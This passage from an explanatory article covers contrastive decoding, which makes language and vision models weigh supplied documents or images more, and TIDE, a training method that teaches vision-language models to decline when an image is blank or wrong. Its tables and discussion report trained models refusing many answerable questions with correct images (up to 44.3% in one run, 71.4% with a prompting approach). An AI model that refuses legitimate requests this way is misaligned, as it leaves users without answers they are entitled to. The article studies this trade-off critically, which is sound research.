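| OPT 30B | 28.4 → 41.0 | 14.7 → 29.0 | 29.4 → 35.5 |
| GPT-Neo 20B | 37.1 → 57.3 | 16.1 → 36.8 | 22.8 → 32.1 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 82.0 → 88.7 | 73.0 → 77.1 | 85.5 → 82.5 |

The method helped most with models that often ignored the document. FLAN-T5, the only instruction-tuned model tested, already followed the document most of the time. It gained little and did slightly worse on the unaltered documents. Recent chat models also mostly follow supplied documents, so they may gain less too.

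The adjustment can make a correct reply less likely when the document is wrong. In the calculation above, if the remembered answer is correct, the chance of a correct reply falls from 60% to 20%. The altered-document test can't reveal this problem, because following the false document counts as success.

The method can also amplify accidental effects. Suppose a stray word has a probability of 1% with the document and 0.01% without it. At α = 1 its score is 0.01² / 0.0001 = 1, higher than the 0.4 for the remembered answer, even though the word is very unlikely either way. A mention of Japan can make "Asia" more likely in a sentence about Greece, and the method would strengthen that effect too.

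Running the model twice doubles the computation, according to *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025). The method also requires identifying which part of the prompt to leave out of the second run. This is easy with an attached document but harder with a riddle, where someone would first have to find the changed words.

Researchers have used the same idea to make models rely more on images, with less convincing results. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) looks at questions about whether an object appears in a picture. It cites an earlier argument that the reported improvements on a standard test of this kind were misleading, and finds that the adjustment strengthens some wrong "yes" answers. That can happen when the image itself suggests the object. A photo of a kitchen table with no cup on it might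 still make "cup" more likely than no photo would, and the adjustment would then make the mistake worse.

### Training a model to decline

Giving the image more weight can't help when the image is missing, and the model should say that it is missing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* argues that ordinary training does little to teach this. If the wording of the question gives away most of the answer, a model that ignores the image has almost as low a loss as one that uses it. The training data also contains no examples with missing or mismatched images, so the model doesn't learn from it how to respond to them.

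The researchers' method, TIDE, first trains the model to match questions with the right images. It then shows the model each question with each of four images: the correct one, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray), and one from an unrelated field. The model learns to answer when the image is correct and to decline otherwise. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on questions it hadn't trained on, averaged over four training runs.

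| Image supplied | What the rate measures | Before training, % | After training, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirages | 73.9 | 0.4 |
| From an unrelated field | Mirages | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| Wrong image of the right kind | Mirages | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Correct | Refusals to answer | 2.6 | 14.8 |

Training almost eliminated mirages on blank images, but the model still answered about a quarter of the questions that came with a wrong image of the right kind. It also refused about one in seven questions that came with the correct image. The overall mirage rate fell for all ten models in the study. These rates are probably too high both before and after training, because the judge model counted more replies as mirages than people did.

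The refusals matter more than the table suggests, because most images upload correctly in normal use. If ten of 1,000 uploads came through blank, then at the table's rates training would prevent about seven mirages and cause about 120 extra refusals. That could be a good trade for medical scans but an irritating one for holiday photos, and uploading a refused photo again probably wouldn't help.

The balance also varied a lot between training runs. Qwen's refusal rate on correct images ranged from 3.5% to 25%. One run of another model, InternVL3-8B, reduced its mirage rate to 2.9%, but the model refused 44.3% of the questions with correct images, and its accuracy on them fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. After training, developers can reduce refusals by making the first word of a refusal less likely, but some mirages then return.

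In further experiments, training Qwen only on correct images raised its mirage rate from 45% to 96%, presumably because every example taught it to answer. Adding blank images to the training eliminated mirages on blank images, but the rate remained about 92% on both kinds of wrong image. A developer who tested that model only by removing the image would have thought the problem was solved. Teaching the model to decline unanswerable questions about correct images didn't work either, with a mirage rate of 77%.

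The elaborate first stage may not be necessary. On the development questions, the second stage alone produced a mirage rate of 6.1% and a refusal rate of 22.2%, while one run with both stages produced rates of 6.0% and 29.2%. The paper's mathematical argument for the first stage also concerns a slightly different training objective from the one the paper uses. Training on the argument's objective left the mirage rate close to its original level.

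Simpler methods can reduce mirages as much, but they lose more answers. Telling the untrained Qwen model to abstain when appropriate lowered the mirage rate to 7.0%, with 38.0% refusals. Making it first decide whether the image supported the question cut mirages to 0.8%, but it then refused 71.4% of the questions with correct images. A separate program that compares the image with the question matched the trained model on mirages but left fewer correct answers (38.4% compared with 45.4%), because it can block answers but not improve them.

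People also have difficulty when an image is of the right kind but is the wrong one. The two people who checked a sample of replies disagreed on 46 of 140 cases with such images, compared with 13 of 140 with blank ones. If a hospital's software attaches another patient's chest X-ray to a question about a fracture, the image may not show that it belongs to someone else. Even a model that reads it perfectly will then give an answer about the wrong person, so the software has to check the patient's identity before the model receives the image.
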